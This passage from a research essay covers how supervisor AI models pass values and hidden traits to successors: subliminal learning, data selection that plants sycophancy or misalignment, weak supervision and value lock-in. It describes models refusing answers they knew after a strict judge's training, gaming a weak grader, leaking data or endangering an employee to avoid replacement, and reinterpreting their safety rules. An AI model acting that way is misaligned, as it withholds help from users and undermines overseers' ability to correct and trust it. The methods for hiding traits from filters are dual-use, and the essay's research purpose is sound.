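A supervisor may also grade its successor generously because the two think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by comparing their mistakes. Since two accurate models often agree by chance, the measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

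In the simplest version of the similarity measure, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by also considering whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

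All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, where it was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%.

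A company that uses its current model to choose among candidate successors may therefore select those that make the same mistakes as that model. The same preference could conceivably help preserve a value, if candidates with the supervisor's values also resemble it in other ways. But Goel and colleagues measured shared mistakes on exam questions, not shared values.

Similarity also reduces what a student can gain from its supervisor. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students improved more when their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. Some of the improvement came from the students' own knowledge. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered correctly on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right. Some also came from the supervisor, since they answered correctly on 42.2% of the questions that the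 supervisor got right but the student trained on correct answers got wrong.

These supervisors were smaller than their students but scored higher when training began, because they had already trained on correct answers. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2% on the tasks, while the students rose from 75.1% to 82.5% during training. The standard experiment therefore only partly reproduces the situation of a supervisor whose successor is already ahead.

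Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Adding more judges may therefore help little. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how errors can accumulate when models judge themselves, until the judge accepts every answer. It concludes that such systems need evidence independent of both the model and its judge.

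### Whether the results extend to values

Weak supervision works well when the student already represents the right answer, and researchers can measure its success when they can check that answer. If the goal is to teach a value such as honesty, the student might already represent it from human writing. A model that has processed many arguments about honesty can probably recognise a misleading answer better than its weaker supervisor can. The supervisor's patchy grades might then be enough to show that the developers want honesty.

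Some values are easier to check than others. If a model reports that its code passed every test, developers can check the report's honesty against a log, but they have no such record of whether an answer was kind or fair. The nearest substitute is people's considered judgement of particular cases, but people disagree, so the ceiling would depend on whom the developers asked.

The main objection is that a model can recognise honesty without being honest. In a labelling task, the student only has to give the right label. In other work, it could learn either to be honest or to do whatever its supervisor will approve. Suppose the supervisor grades 1,000 answers and misjudges 50 of them. A student that is always honest scores 950 points, while one that always gives the answer the supervisor will approve scores 1,000. A stronger student is likely to be better at predicting what the supervisor will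 approve.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But those students had no special practice in imitating weak models, whereas future models will have learned how people think and judge from vast amounts of human text.

The pattern of a supervisor's mistakes may matter more than their number. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that students can escape some of a supervisor's errors but tend to learn systematic ones, such as sycophancy, because a simple rule fits so many of the grades. It proposes explicitly describing the evaluator to the student during training, then describing an ideal evaluator when people use the model. This could separate the value being taught from the supervisor's flaws, if developers can describe those flaws.

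*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) is the closest experiment to a test of values. Yue and Vance trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know" when unsure, which is a simple form of honesty. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score only if the model was more likely than not to be right. In most of the 814 training runs, another model or a simple rule graded the answers.

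Graders that knew the answers helped students answer only about one more new question in a hundred correctly. Goel and colleagues found that students learned more from their supervisors, probably because those supervisors supplied labels, which contain an answer. A grade can only favour one of the answers the student already gives.

Students easily picked up a judge's tendency to reject answers to a whole category of question. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. On questions not used in training, its student then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before. The researchers also copied a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. Refusals rose from 5% with all 12 accepted to 90% with all 12 rejected.

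The students also withheld many answers that their judges would have accepted. They still knew the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the strict judge's student named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name before. Accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't reveal the problem, and a majority vote of five judges led to the same problem.

This is fairly good evidence that a few grades can change how a model behaves across a class of cases. A weaker supervisor might therefore be able to instil a value without knowing all the answers, but a small systematic error could spread just as widely. Most of the judges were slightly larger than their students, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the supervisor is much weaker than the student.

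Yue and Vance found that students did about as well when they were rewarded for matching their own most common earlier answer. This works for facts the student already knows, but with values it would tend to preserve whatever leaning the base model already had.

A model may also misidentify the value that its examples illustrate. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine models a user's choices in which a value always coincided with a surface feature. For instance, the user might always choose an option that avoided harm and used formal language. They then separated the value from the feature and asked the models which option the user would prefer. The models followed the value only 30% of the time, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

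The test is deliberately harsh, since the examples fit both interpretations equally well. It also measures how models predict someone else's choices from examples in a prompt, not what they value after training. But it shows that a more capable successor won't necessarily draw the intended lesson, much as Kuhn's chemist and physicist learned different lessons from the same examples.

Developers could reduce the ambiguity by choosing examples in which the value and the surface feature conflict. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a way to sort existing data for this purpose. For each of 66 values, a language model estimates which of two answers, if either, a judge committed to that value would prefer.

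Honesty about completed work would be a good value to test directly. A weaker model could grade a stronger model's reports on programming tasks without seeing the test logs, while researchers used the logs to identify false reports. They would train one copy of the stronger model on the weaker model's grades and another on grades based on the logs. If the weaker model reported honestly on 80% of the same tasks, the first copy on 89% and the second on 98%, the first copy would have closed half of the honesty gap between the weaker model and the second copy. The researchers should also compare the kinds of false reports that the weaker model usually caught with the kinds it usually missed. If the first copy stopped making only the kinds that were usually caught, it would have learned what the weaker model could detect rather than learned to be honest.

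## Tracking traits that pass through training data

Developers usually check a supervisor model's text before they train a successor on it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this check can miss a trait that passes to the successor, because the text may contain no visible sign of it. They published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues told a supervisor model to love owls in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They asked it to continue lists of numbers and threw away every answer that contained anything else. Then they trained a student, a copy of the same model without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Although the training data never mentioned animals, the student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal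 learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Traits could also pass through computer code and written reasoning, but not every trait passed through every kind of text. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* reports that in GPT-4.1 nano, a preference for sequoias passed through numbers but not through code.

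In these experiments, traits passed only if the supervisor and student shared a base model or behaved very much alike. A toy example suggests why. Suppose a model has only two weights, training it to prefer owls changes them by +2 and +1, and the numbers it outputs depend on the first weight minus the second. The supervisor's numbers then shift by 2 − 1 = 1. A student from the same base model has to reproduce that shift, and the smallest change to its weights that does so is +0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each of the student's changes by the supervisor's and adding the results gives 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5. Because the total is positive, the student has moved partly in the supervisor's direction, towards preferring owls.

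For small training steps, the total can't be negative. If the supervisor's numbers shift by *s*, the student's change is proportional to *s*, and its overlap with the supervisor's change is proportional to *s*², which is never negative. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this. In a different base model, the weights have different effects, so learning the same numbers might not change the student's preference for owls, or might even reduce it.

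They also showed the effect in a very small network that reads handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs. The student started from the same weights as the supervisor and was trained only to match the supervisor's spare outputs on images of random noise. It learned to recognise digits without seeing any.

### Whether the training method is to blame

Most experiments with open models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers. If a grid is 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning can change all 16 million numbers. LoRA leaves the grid unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, one 4,000 by *r* and the other *r* by 4,000. If *r*, the rank, is 8, training adjusts only 64,000 numbers.

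Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank and found that subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks. Students picked up a preference for cats best at rank 8 and for owls, eagles and wolves at rank 64. The effect was weak at the lowest and highest ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile artefact of LoRA.

Whether students showed the trait also depended on the system prompt. Students that were trained with a prompt telling them they were ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers when given that prompt, but in no more than 1% when given Qwen's usual prompt.

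Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect only with low-rank training, but proposed a mechanism for the effect. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the activations, on average, in a particular direction, even when the model is only writing numbers. Researchers call this shift a steering vector, because adding it to an ordinary model's activations can make the model behave as if it had received the instruction.

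Blank and colleagues found that training on the supervisor's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the steering vector. When they removed the shift from the supervisor while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they reversed the student's shift after training, more than half of its preference disappeared. The steering vector therefore seems to be the main cause, but not the only one.

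This account also predicts which traits will pass on. Adding the steering vector to Qwen never produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't acquire these preferences from numbers either.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that much of this depended on the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, at every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, traits passed on most strongly at the lowest ranks. With about 26,000 number sequences, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Preferences for frogs and rabbits also passed on strongly at rank 1.

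Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference for cats, but it needed far more data. Training on 500,000 different sequences passed the preference on strongly, both with full fine-tuning and at every rank tested. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times didn't have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible student can memorise a small dataset, but that with a large one it is simpler to learn the preference that influenced all the examples.

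This is good evidence against the claim that LoRA alone causes subliminal learning. It also means a clean result from a small test is weak evidence about a company's full training run, which may use much more of the same kind of data. But Nief and colleagues were right that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt.

More complicated traits can also pass to students. Feng and colleagues repeated two experiments by Jan Dubiński and colleagues. In one, a supervisor that was good at counting letters answered ordinary questions, and students trained on its answers got better at it too. In the other, a supervisor answered in French only when a question contained a woman's name. Low-rank students picked up this habit from number sequences, and a tester who never used a woman's name would have missed it.

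### Different base models and related traits

Blank and colleagues think that subliminal learning fails when the supervisor and student have different base models, because the models represent the same concept with different activations. Feng and colleagues found a small effect even with different base models. They trained a Qwen student and a student based on Meta's Llama on a million number sequences generated by a Qwen supervisor with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

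Ordinary language can carry a hidden trait between models much better. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, didn't ask a supervisor to write anything. They took an existing collection of preference data, in which each question comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used a model to choose some of the pairs. To plant a love of owls, they gave each pair this score:

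score = ln(preferred ÷ rejected, with the owl instruction) − ln(preferred ÷ rejected, without it)

Here "preferred" and "rejected" stand for the probabilities the model gives the two answers. If the preferred answer is normally 1.5 times as likely as the rejected one, and 1.8 times as likely when the model is told to love owls, the score is ln 1.8 − ln 1.5 = 0.18. A pair about tax returns may have only a faint statistical connection with owls, but thousands of such connections can add up.

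Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs acquired the trait even when their architecture differed from that of the model that chose the data. The method could make a student answer in Spanish even though the data contained no Spanish. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the method to plant sycophancy and misalignment. Every student model tested showed more of the planted trait than it did after training on randomly chosen pairs.

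Syla and Li's lecture notes of the same title (2026) explain that this should work if different models represent questions and answers in similar ways. Models may not represent number sequences similarly. The finding matters for supervisor models that grade answers, because they also decide which answer in a pair the successor should prefer. Their choices might give the successor a trait by accident, though probably less efficiently than a method designed to do so.

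Some traits that seem hidden may just be ones the filter missed. Andrew Draganov and colleagues asked supervisor models with preferences such as a liking for Catholicism to answer ordinary questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject or that a judge model found suspicious, yet the preference still passed to other families of models. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the surviving answers about ordinary topics contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A different judge rejected about half of a sample of the answers containing such words, but only 2% of the others. When they had that judge filter newly written answers, students named Catholicism about half as often, so better filtering reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

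Students can also acquire a trait related to the supervisor's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tested 30 colours, 30 animals and 30 cities. A supervisor that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. The paper measured proportional increases in probability, so a threefold rise from 4% to 12% counts for more than a twofold rise from 1% to 2%. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the supervisor's own, and in 56.4% a trait from the same group did. Each student shared its supervisor's base model.

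Nobody has shown that values spread to related values in the same way. If they do, a supervisor that admits uncertainty might produce a student that hedges even when it knows the answer, and that student would still pass a test that checked only whether it admits uncertainty.

### Ten generations of owls

These experiments all stop after one step. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations in each of three lineages. They first fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 short answers that named the owl. This model wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists, and a filter kept only those containing nothing but digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of Qwen was trained on the remaining lists, then wrote lists to train the next copy, and so on. Only the first model in each lineage was trained on text about owls.

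They asked every model to choose an animal, using 20 different questions and collecting three answers to each. The first supervisors mentioned owls in every answer. The next generation did so in 100 of 180 answers (55.6%) and the tenth in 38 of 180 (21.1%). Qwen without the training mentioned none in 300 answers, so the preference had lasted.

The largest loss came at the first step, but that was also the only step at which the training material changed from owl text to numbers. After that, each generation kept about 86% of the previous one's rate up to the fifth generation, and about 93% from then on. If the early rate of loss had continued, the tenth generation would have mentioned owls in only about 14% of answers. A forecast based on the first few generations can therefore underestimate how long a trait will last, including an unwanted one. Ten generations are too few to tell whether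 the owl trait would vanish or level off.

Vo and colleagues also looked for the preference inside the models. They measured how the owl training had shifted the first supervisors' activations from the base model's, and used the average direction of that shift as a probe. To avoid circularity, they tested each lineage with a direction taken from the other two. In one of the later layers, the tenth-generation students kept about 57.5% of their supervisors' shift in that direction, even though they mentioned owls only about a fifth as often.

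The gap became much wider when they removed Qwen's default system prompt, which every student had seen in training. None of the tenth-generation students mentioned an owl in any of their 180 answers, but the probe still gave a positive reading on every question. Without the prompt, the first supervisors still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of answers, so removing it hadn't simply made the question harder.

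To test whether the reading was meaningful, the researchers measured the shift from the base model to each tenth-generation student under the default prompt. They then added a shift in the same direction to the activations of an untrained copy of Qwen. Without a system prompt, this copy mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, although the students had mentioned none. The same procedure with a student from a lineage that never had the preference produced no mentions of owls.

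The simplest explanation is that the students had learned to express the preference only under the prompt they trained with, as in the wolf experiment. Without that prompt, their activations moved only about 30% as far in the owl direction, which may have been too little to change their answers. A developer who tested these students without the default prompt would have wrongly concluded that the preference was gone.

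A positive probe reading doesn't prove that a trait can affect behaviour. In a fourth lineage, the first supervisor wrote so much text among its numbers that the filter rejected nearly everything, and its students never acquired the preference. Under the default prompt, their probe readings were still 15% to 18% of their supervisor's. Without that prompt, their readings fell to about zero, while the three main lineages still had 26% to 29%. The probe also requires access to supervisors known to have the trait, so it can't find a trait that nobody suspects.

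The three lineages don't show what would happen to a typical one. Vo and colleagues chose the first supervisor in advance, but chose the other two because most of their number lists passed the filter. Eight supervisors that differed only in the random choices made during training all mentioned owls in every answer, yet the share of their lists that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The students were also copies of the same model as their supervisors and no more capable. A more capable successor might be better or worse at picking up such a trait. A harmless preference for owls may also behave differently from honesty, which can conflict with a model's other goals.

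### Traits that show in the text

The owl preference declined when the training data contained only numbers. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the training text shows the trait openly. They used seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism, mystical bliss and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They gave a model one of these traits, trained a fresh copy of the original model on its output, and repeated the process. Another model scored each generation's answers from 1 to 100 on coherence and on how strongly they showed the trait.

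The traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough training examples, mystical bliss lasted at least 20 generations without growing stronger. Results were less predictable with small samples. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth generation. When the researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same first model, changing only the random choices in later generations, the trait never grew.

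They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth generation or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than the first model's. When models learned from free-form documents instead of answers to questions, this happened in only 12 of 270 trials. The models that became more extreme often stopped making sense, including one "lucky" model that eventually replied mostly with emojis of good-luck charms.

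One training method did amplify traits reliably. The researchers showed a model pairs of answers and trained it to prefer the newest model's answer to the original model's. When they kept training the same model across generations, superstitious optimism and bliss kept growing, sometimes to an extreme, and the answers often remained fairly coherent. This growth mostly disappeared when they started each generation from the original model.

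This setup simplifies real feedback by having the newest model's answer always win, whereas real users may like a little flattery but dislike a lot of it. The comparison with copying is still useful, because training a student to copy its predecessor's answers doesn't push it further than the predecessor went, while repeatedly preferring the newer answer pushes it further each time.

Roe and colleagues' traits generally lasted better than the owl preference, probably because their student models' training data included examples of the trait. The comparison is rough because one team counted mentions of owls and the other used a model's ratings of answers to 12 questions per trait. Both teams worked mainly with small models and small datasets. Roe and colleagues also started each generation from the same original model, so they didn't test whether a trait would survive a change of base model.

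### When a judge chooses the answers

A judge that picks which of a model's answers to train on can strengthen or weaken a value. In July 2026, a researcher tried to forecast this shift with the selection term of the Price equation, using two open models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Some copies of the models had learned to prefer risky gambles and others to write insecure code.

In each round, the model wrote six answers to every question. The judge compared each with an alternative answer and kept the two it liked best, and the model then trained on those. Before training, the researcher measured two quantities. Spread is the standard deviation of the six answers' scores on the value. Agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. The forecast is

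next value = average of the six answers + spread × agreement

Suppose a model is offered gambles, and on each question three of its answers take the risk (scoring 1) and three refuse it (scoring 0). The average is 0.5 and the spread is 0.5. If the judge's agreement with risk-taking is 0.6, the forecast is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the judge kept two risky answers on 60% of questions and one of each kind on the other 40%, the kept answers would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The forecast would then be exactly right if training moved the model all the way to that average.

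The formula has no separate term for how strict the judge is because that term is about 1 when the judge keeps two answers out of six. If scores follow a bell curve, the best two of six average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping only the best answer would shift the value about a third further, so developers who use a different rule would need to adjust the formula.

Across 367 rounds, spread times agreement explained about 80% of the variation in how far the chosen answers differed from the average. The average value of the chosen answers predicted the model's next measured value with a typical error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, a modest improvement over the 0.128 error from assuming no change. The improvement was much larger over a whole run. Measurements from the first round alone predicted the final value with an error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming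 no change.

The two quantities also suggest ways to intervene. In one run, the model's answers had become so similar that the judge had little basis for preferring one over another. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the value began to move again. In another run, the value had nearly reached the top of the scale, and the researcher reversed the trend by replacing the judge with one that always preferred the least risky answer. Each result was seen in only one run.

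The forecast's main weakness is that agreement changes as the model changes. A judge may prefer risky answers while the alternatives are dull, then turn against them when every answer is reckless. In one group of runs that differed only in their random choices, some values rose and others fell, which a forecast with fixed agreement can't predict. The experiments also lasted only a few rounds, and the score for insecure code was based on the model's description of its coding habits, not on code it wrote.

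Still, this is more useful to developers than a general warning about drift, because they can measure both quantities before training. If a judge prefers answers that hide a failure, its agreement with honesty will be negative, and developers can replace it.

### Starting from a new base model

A successor built on a new base model probably won't pick up many traits from meaningless data such as number sequences. This lowers the risk of passing on unwanted quirks, but good traits won't carry over this way either. If developers want the successor to report its failures, they need examples in which a model visibly does so, or preferences that reward it.

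Some new models share part of their training with other models, because a company may continue training an old base model or build two models from the same early version. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from each of two OLMo 3 models, one of them trained to reason at length, helped to predict text written by the other. Developers should therefore check what their models have in common before relying on a change of base model to remove a hidden trait.

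Traits that pass through ordinary language or through choices between answers are more likely to carry over to a new base model, though how well they do will depend on that model as well as on the data. Roe and colleagues saw steady traits in experiments that repeatedly went back to the same base model, and superstition or honesty might be harder to teach to a different one.

A judge's effect will also change if the new model's answers have a different spread. Suppose an old model gives three honest reports and three misleading ones on each question, so the spread is 0.5. With an agreement of 0.6, an honest judge would raise honesty by 0.30 in one round. If a new model's reports are nearly all misleading and the spread is 0.1, the same judge would raise honesty by 0.06. The judge's agreement may also fall if the new model is good enough to make misleading reports look honest.

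Vo and colleagues' probe can't simply be moved to the new model, because it measures movement away from a base model that the supervisor and student share. Their finding about system prompts still matters, because a successor that shows no sign of a trait under one prompt may show it under the prompt it was trained with.

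## Choosing which values to hold fixed and how to teach them

Developers who can influence what a successor inherits also have to decide what it should inherit. Medical researchers, including many who were careful and honest by the standards of their day, once commonly experimented on patients without asking for consent. If they had passed on all their values unchanged, their successors would have stayed careful and honest but would never have started asking for consent. But a later generation might have become dishonest if every value had been free to change.

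Developers can fix one part of a value and leave another open to revision. They might fix the aim of leaving people with an accurate picture, while letting each generation of models improve its judgement of which statements mislead. They could also fix the process for revising values, for example by requiring people to approve every change.

Anthropic has taken a position close to this. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic gives it priority because today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values. If a model accepts correction, people can repair its other values later. Honesty deserves similar protection, because people can't repair a fault that the model hides from them. But relying on correction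 makes the outcome depend on whoever does the correcting, and their values may be flawed too.

The evidence from science gives limited guidance on which values to hold fixed. Many of the most successful students moved away from their mentors' topics, but records of topics don't show whether those students kept their mentors' norms. A student who leaves painkillers for nerve chemistry may or may not keep reporting failed experiments. So the records don't establish that a lineage should fix its norms and let its subject matter change. The studies of patenting and data sharing did examine conduct, but they didn't test whether students who kept their mentor's habits did better science.

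### How stable values could become

People have always passed on their values imperfectly, through children, students and translated books. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human) would make it possible to preserve values far more exactly.

A computer can protect a file from accidental changes by keeping three copies and repairing any disagreement by majority once a year. If each digit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a year, the chance that it changes in two copies in the same year, and is lost, is about three in a trillion. Developers could store an entire AI system this way, not just a text. Later generations could then ask it to judge unforeseen situations, which would remove much of the ambiguity of written principles.

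An AI system that keeps learning might still change its values, especially if they consist of many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to, rather than one separate component. Forethought suggests restarting a fresh copy of the original system for important decisions, telling it only what it needs to know, and frequently resetting systems that do routine work. A majority vote among copies could deal with random changes. If five copies each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time, but a vote doesn't help if all five misunderstand the case in the same way.

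Forethought thinks an institution could more likely than not eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to, and could then pursue its values for millions of years if it also had uncontested power. It claims only that this is feasible, and it assumes that somebody has already worked out how to give an AI system the intended values. Today's companies also have a harder task than storing a model's values, because they replace each model with a more capable one, often built on a new base model. Keeping an intact copy of the old model doesn't put its values into the new one, and the old model may not understand the decisions its successor faces.

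Fixing badly chosen values could be disastrous, but without some stability people might lose good ones, such as a commitment to democracy. Because new ideas can change values, a very cautious institution might try to preserve its AI systems' values by halting work in philosophy, or even technological progress. Under such a policy, the medical researchers' successors would have kept their old norms only because nobody could argue for consent.

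### Why competition may keep changing them

Others expect competition to prevent such stability. Suppose two companies each need six months to build a model, and one of them spends another six months checking that the new model shares the old one's values. In three years, the careful company produces three generations and its rival produces six. If customers prefer the more capable models, the rival's models will spread, whatever their values have become. A lineage of AI systems that builds its own successors could gain the same advantage by not checking their values.

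An AI system with stable values could in principle copy its rivals' methods while it competes and pursue its own aims once it has won. This works only if its values survive all the changes it makes to itself and its successors, and it is uncertain whether they would. But a lineage that changes too freely does not spread its own values. Competition might therefore favour moderately faithful copying over very strict or very loose copying. Laws or agreements between companies could reduce the advantage of skipping checks on whether values are preserved.

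Economists have begun to model these pressures. According to *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Ely and Szentes treat AI as software that spreads itself under natural selection, while Chassang studies whether alignment with human welfare survives in populations of interacting agents. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models agents that are copied according to their actions and finds that a lineage grows fastest when the share of the time it takes an action equals the share of the time that action would succeed.

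A simple case shows why. Suppose that in 80% of rounds the environment rewards agents for completing a task, and in the other 20% it rewards them for refusing because the task would break a rule. An agent that takes the rewarded action leaves two copies, and the others leave none. If members of a lineage refuse with probability *f*, then over many rounds

typical growth per round = 2 × (1 − *f*)^0.8 × *f*^0.2

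A lineage grows by about 21% per round if it refuses 20% of the time, and by about 5% if it refuses 5% of the time. A lineage that never refuses dies out in the first round that rewards refusal. But it grows fastest in a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, so developers who select models there will choose the lineage least suited to the outside world. *Alignment by Socialization* also warns that agents can break rules long before their prevailing disposition changes.

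The economist Robin Hanson is more relaxed about such change, pointing out that descendants' values have always differed from their ancestors'. He is right, and this is a reason not to treat every difference between a model and its successor as a failure. Some changes are improvements, as the case of medical consent shows. But past generations all had human bodies and needed food, company and care in childhood, which probably limited how far their values could move. AI successors may lack those limits. The fact that values have always changed is also no reason to stop trying to influence how they change.

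### Rules, reasons and examples

A company that has chosen a value can teach it through rules, reasons or examples. It might give a model the rule "never delete a log", explain that people need logs to find out what went wrong, or show it conversations in which an assistant keeps a log. These methods give different guidance when a patient asks a hospital's AI system to delete a log containing her medical details. The rule forbids deleting the log, while the reason suggests removing the details and leaving a note that something was removed. The examples are consistent with either refusing the request or removing only the details.

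Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. The January 2026 version mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a commentary on the document, predicts that these explanations will help a very capable model extend the principles to new situations and still hold them when it reflects on them. This prediction is reasonable, and researchers have begun to test the part about new situations.

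In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model learns from documents that discuss its specification, the written account of how it should behave. In one experiment, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that attributed a taste for certain cheeses to valuing affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed the same taste to a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

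This is good evidence that explaining the reasons behind ambiguous examples can determine what a model learns from them. When Ashkinaze and colleagues gave models examples in which a value always coincided with a surface feature, the models usually followed the feature. Explaining the examples beforehand may prevent that mistake.

Li and colleagues then tested something closer to a real safety problem. They put models in charge of a company's email and let them discover that they might soon be replaced. The models could protect themselves by leaking data or endangering an employee. Training on specification documents and then on ordinary conversations that complied with the specification lowered the rate of misconduct from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, lowered the rates only to 48%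 and 14%. But with far more conversations, the second model did about as well without the documents, so part of the documents' value may be that they reduce the number of conversations needed.

To compare reasons with rules, the researchers wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind each rule, and the last broke each rule into many detailed subrules and was as long as the one with explanations. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, so this experiment doesn't show that reasons are better than detailed rules overall. Reasons did have an advantage against one particular fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

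| Model | Rules only | Rules with subrules | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

In these tests, models talked themselves out of rules more often when they had only the bare rules than when they also had the reasons, even though knowing the reason for a rule could let a model argue that it seems not to apply. But the experiment involved two fairly small models and one kind of temptation, and a more capable successor may be better at finding clever exceptions.

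That worry is a reason to keep some firm rules as well. *Alignment by Socialization* points out that an agent that weighs a rule against the value of completing a task can be led to break the rule if the task is valuable enough. If breaking the rule counts as a loss of 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 is enough. A firm rule forbids the action whatever the task is worth, but it can produce bad results in cases its writers didn't foresee. Firm rules therefore suit conduct that is almost never justified, such as helping to build a weapon that could kill millions, better than everyday questions of tact or privacy.

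Anthropic has reported similar lessons from training Claude. Some training reduced misconduct on one kind of test but not in separate automated audits. Documents about Claude's constitution and fiction about admirable AI systems improved Claude's behaviour, although they looked nothing like the tests. Demonstrations of good conduct were often not enough, and the best methods included teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others.

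*teaching claude why*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, describes one of the useful datasets, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice that fits its constitution. In the tests, the AI system itself faces the dilemma. Three million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) of this advice brought the same improvement as about 28 times as much data that resembled the tests.

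Training with rewards can also generalise. OpenAI mixed a small share of training on beneficial traits into otherwise standard reinforcement learning and reported broad improvements outside that data. Companies therefore have some evidence for all of these methods, but none of the experiments had a trained model teach another. To find out whether teaching reasons has a more lasting effect than teaching rules, researchers would need to have each trained model teach the next and see which successors still behaved well in unfamiliar cases.

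### Correcting a fault only where developers can see it

However they teach a value, developers can correct a model only in the situations they train it on. Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model this as a problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The principal trains the agent in some situations, and the agent's bias adjusts in the rest. A small example, separate from their model, shows why overcorrecting a fault can be best.

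Suppose a model overstates the success of its work by 10 points, and developers can check half of its tasks. On those tasks, training lowers its reports by *c* points. On the unchecked tasks, its reports fall by only a share *s* of that correction. If the harm from an error grows with its square, so that one large error is worse than two errors half the size, then

average harm = ½(10 − *c*)² + ½(10 − *sc*)²

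The harm is smallest when

*c* = 10(1 + *s*)/(1 + *s*²)

| Share of the correction that carries over | Best correction | Error on checked tasks | Error on unchecked tasks | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12 | −2 | +4 | 10 |
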